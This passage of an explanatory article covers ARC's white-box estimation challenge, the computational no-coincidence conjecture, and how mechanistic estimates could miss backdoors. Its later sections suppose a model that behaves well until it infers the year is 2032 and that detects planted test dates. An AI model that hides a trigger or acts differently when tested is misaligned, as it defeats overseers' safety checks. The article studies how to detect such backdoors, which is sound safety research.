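Deduction from the weights could still make sampling more accurate. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi calculated the averages for the first nine layers analytically. They compared the ninth-layer result with their sampled averages and used the difference to correct the estimate for the final layer. On 50 networks, this reduced the error by 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 26%.

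Whether analytic methods win depends heavily on the shape of the network. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, an entrant divided the error of an analytic method by that of plain sampling with a matched budget. Values below 1 favour the analytic method:

| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
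| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The Phase 1 networks, with 32 layers and a width of 256, were almost exactly at the break-even point for plain sampling, so the improved samplers performed better.

For Phase 2 the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive, and the change worked. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September and, by 504aldo's figures, scored about 200 times better than sampling.

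504aldo achieved such a low error partly by fitting a rule to examples rather than deducing it. Tracking the fourth-order cumulants in full took too much computation, so 504aldo replaced part of them with a multiple of the covariance, using one multiple per layer fitted on eight example networks. This halved the error, but nobody had established why the rule holds. Such a rule may fail on networks unlike the examples, which is the weakness ARC wants to avoid.

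### Coincidences that need a reason

Both the presumption of independence and the matching sampling principle assume that a striking pattern has an explanation someone could write down. In 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits have $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and a circuit has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

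There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a random output also ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n=10$, we would expect about a thousand exceptions to $P$. The chance of no exceptions is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$, so a circuit with property $P$ almost certainly has it for a reason.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that a fast program can check such reasons. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time checker that receives the circuit and an explanation of polynomial length, such that:

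- for every circuit with property $P$, some explanation makes the checker accept
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the explanations would be proofs. Short proofs of this kind for every circuit with the property would imply $\mathsf{NP}=\mathsf{coNP}$, just as short proofs about all ReLU networks would. The conjecture avoids this by letting the checker accept some circuits that lack the property. Refuting the conjecture would also be very hard, because a refutation would prove $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$. The conjecture is true if $\mathsf{NP}=\mathsf{coNP}$, so refuting it would show that $\mathsf{NP}\ne\mathsf{coNP}$, which implies $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$.

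A similar conjecture about neural networks requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise, a pattern in the outputs might be common among random networks. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson worked out which wide networks meet this requirement. The activation function must be nonlinear, and its average must be zero when its input is normally distributed.

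Plain ReLU fails this test, because its average output is about 0.4. Two perpendicular inputs start with a cosine similarity of 0, but after one wide random layer with ReLU it is

$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2}=\frac1\pi\approx0.32$$

and it keeps rising in later layers. Subtracting 0.4 from each unit's output removes the effect. Dunbar and Aaronson proposed wide networks with zero-mean activation functions as a baseline for the conjecture, in place of random circuits.

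Even if the conjecture is true, it only says that explanations exist, not that anyone can find them.

### When the missing mechanism is the dangerous one

If researchers misunderstand a network, a compact proof certifies less than it could have, but a mechanistic estimate may be wrong. Suppose the three conditions in ARC's example all depend on one hidden switch, which is on for one input in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate of $10^{-18}$.

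ARC worries about such a switch. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could put false dates in its input, but the model might detect other details that don't fit. An estimator given information about the switch could account for it. Without that information, it would treat the harmful parts of the network as rarely acting together, and would rate the model as safe.

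ARC answers that the explanation has to include the switch. Hilton accepts that finding a backdoor (a deliberately hidden trigger) efficiently in a finished network may be impossible, so ARC proposes to build the explanation during training. A second algorithm would follow the training run, with access to the same random choices, and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could help a developer who controls the training, but not someone who has only the finished weights.

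The proposal's accuracy guarantee would hold only on average over training runs, so the estimate for a particular network could still be badly wrong. The estimator also might not be able to check the explanation. ARC gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random settings and keeps an unusually unlucky one. The second algorithm can report that this happened but has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to accept the report without proof.

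An accurate estimate can also miss an attack, because it applies to a distribution of inputs and an attacker chooses a single input. ARC plans to search for the distribution with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe and train the model against it. Testers would not need to find the exact trigger. In Hilton's example, they might choose the president's name in a news article at random and hope that some of the resulting articles would convince the model. This is easier than finding a working prompt, but someone still has to choose a family of distributions that includes the trigger.

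### Explanations as large as the network

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable. Only an algorithm would use them. ARC argues that they should not have to be much longer than the weights, because a network with far more structure than its weights have room for would be an outrageous coincidence. This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem. If finding the explanation took as much computing as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

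The harder problem is finding the explanation. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses it in a sequence of posts about the obstacles to ARC's plans. Training only has to reduce a loss, and it often produces mechanisms that nobody planned. A search for explanations would have to explain every one of them, including any that are much easier to learn than to explain. ARC conjectures that an explaining algorithm can always keep pace with training, but has not proved it. By late 2025, its most advanced work on trained networks concerned MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changed only the output weights, and it had only a partial solution even for those.

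A working language model would be far more complicated, because it runs in a loop and may call another program as it writes. Hilton agrees that the method would eventually have to cover both the loop and the other program, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious".
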